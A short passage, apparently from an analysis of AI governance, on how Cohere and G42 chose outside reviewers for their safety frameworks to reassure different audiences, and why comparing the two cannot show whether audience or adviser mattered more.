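But companies choose their advisers. Cohere sent its framework to the Ada Lovelace Institute for review and might have ignored a review from METR. G42 wanted to reassure governments and Cohere wanted to reassure corporate customers, and each picked experts its audience was likely to respect. Because the two companies differ in both audience and advisers, comparing them can't show which mattered more. The Technology Innovation Institute's case could help if someone found out whether METR or SaferAI had ever offered it the advice that G42 took.
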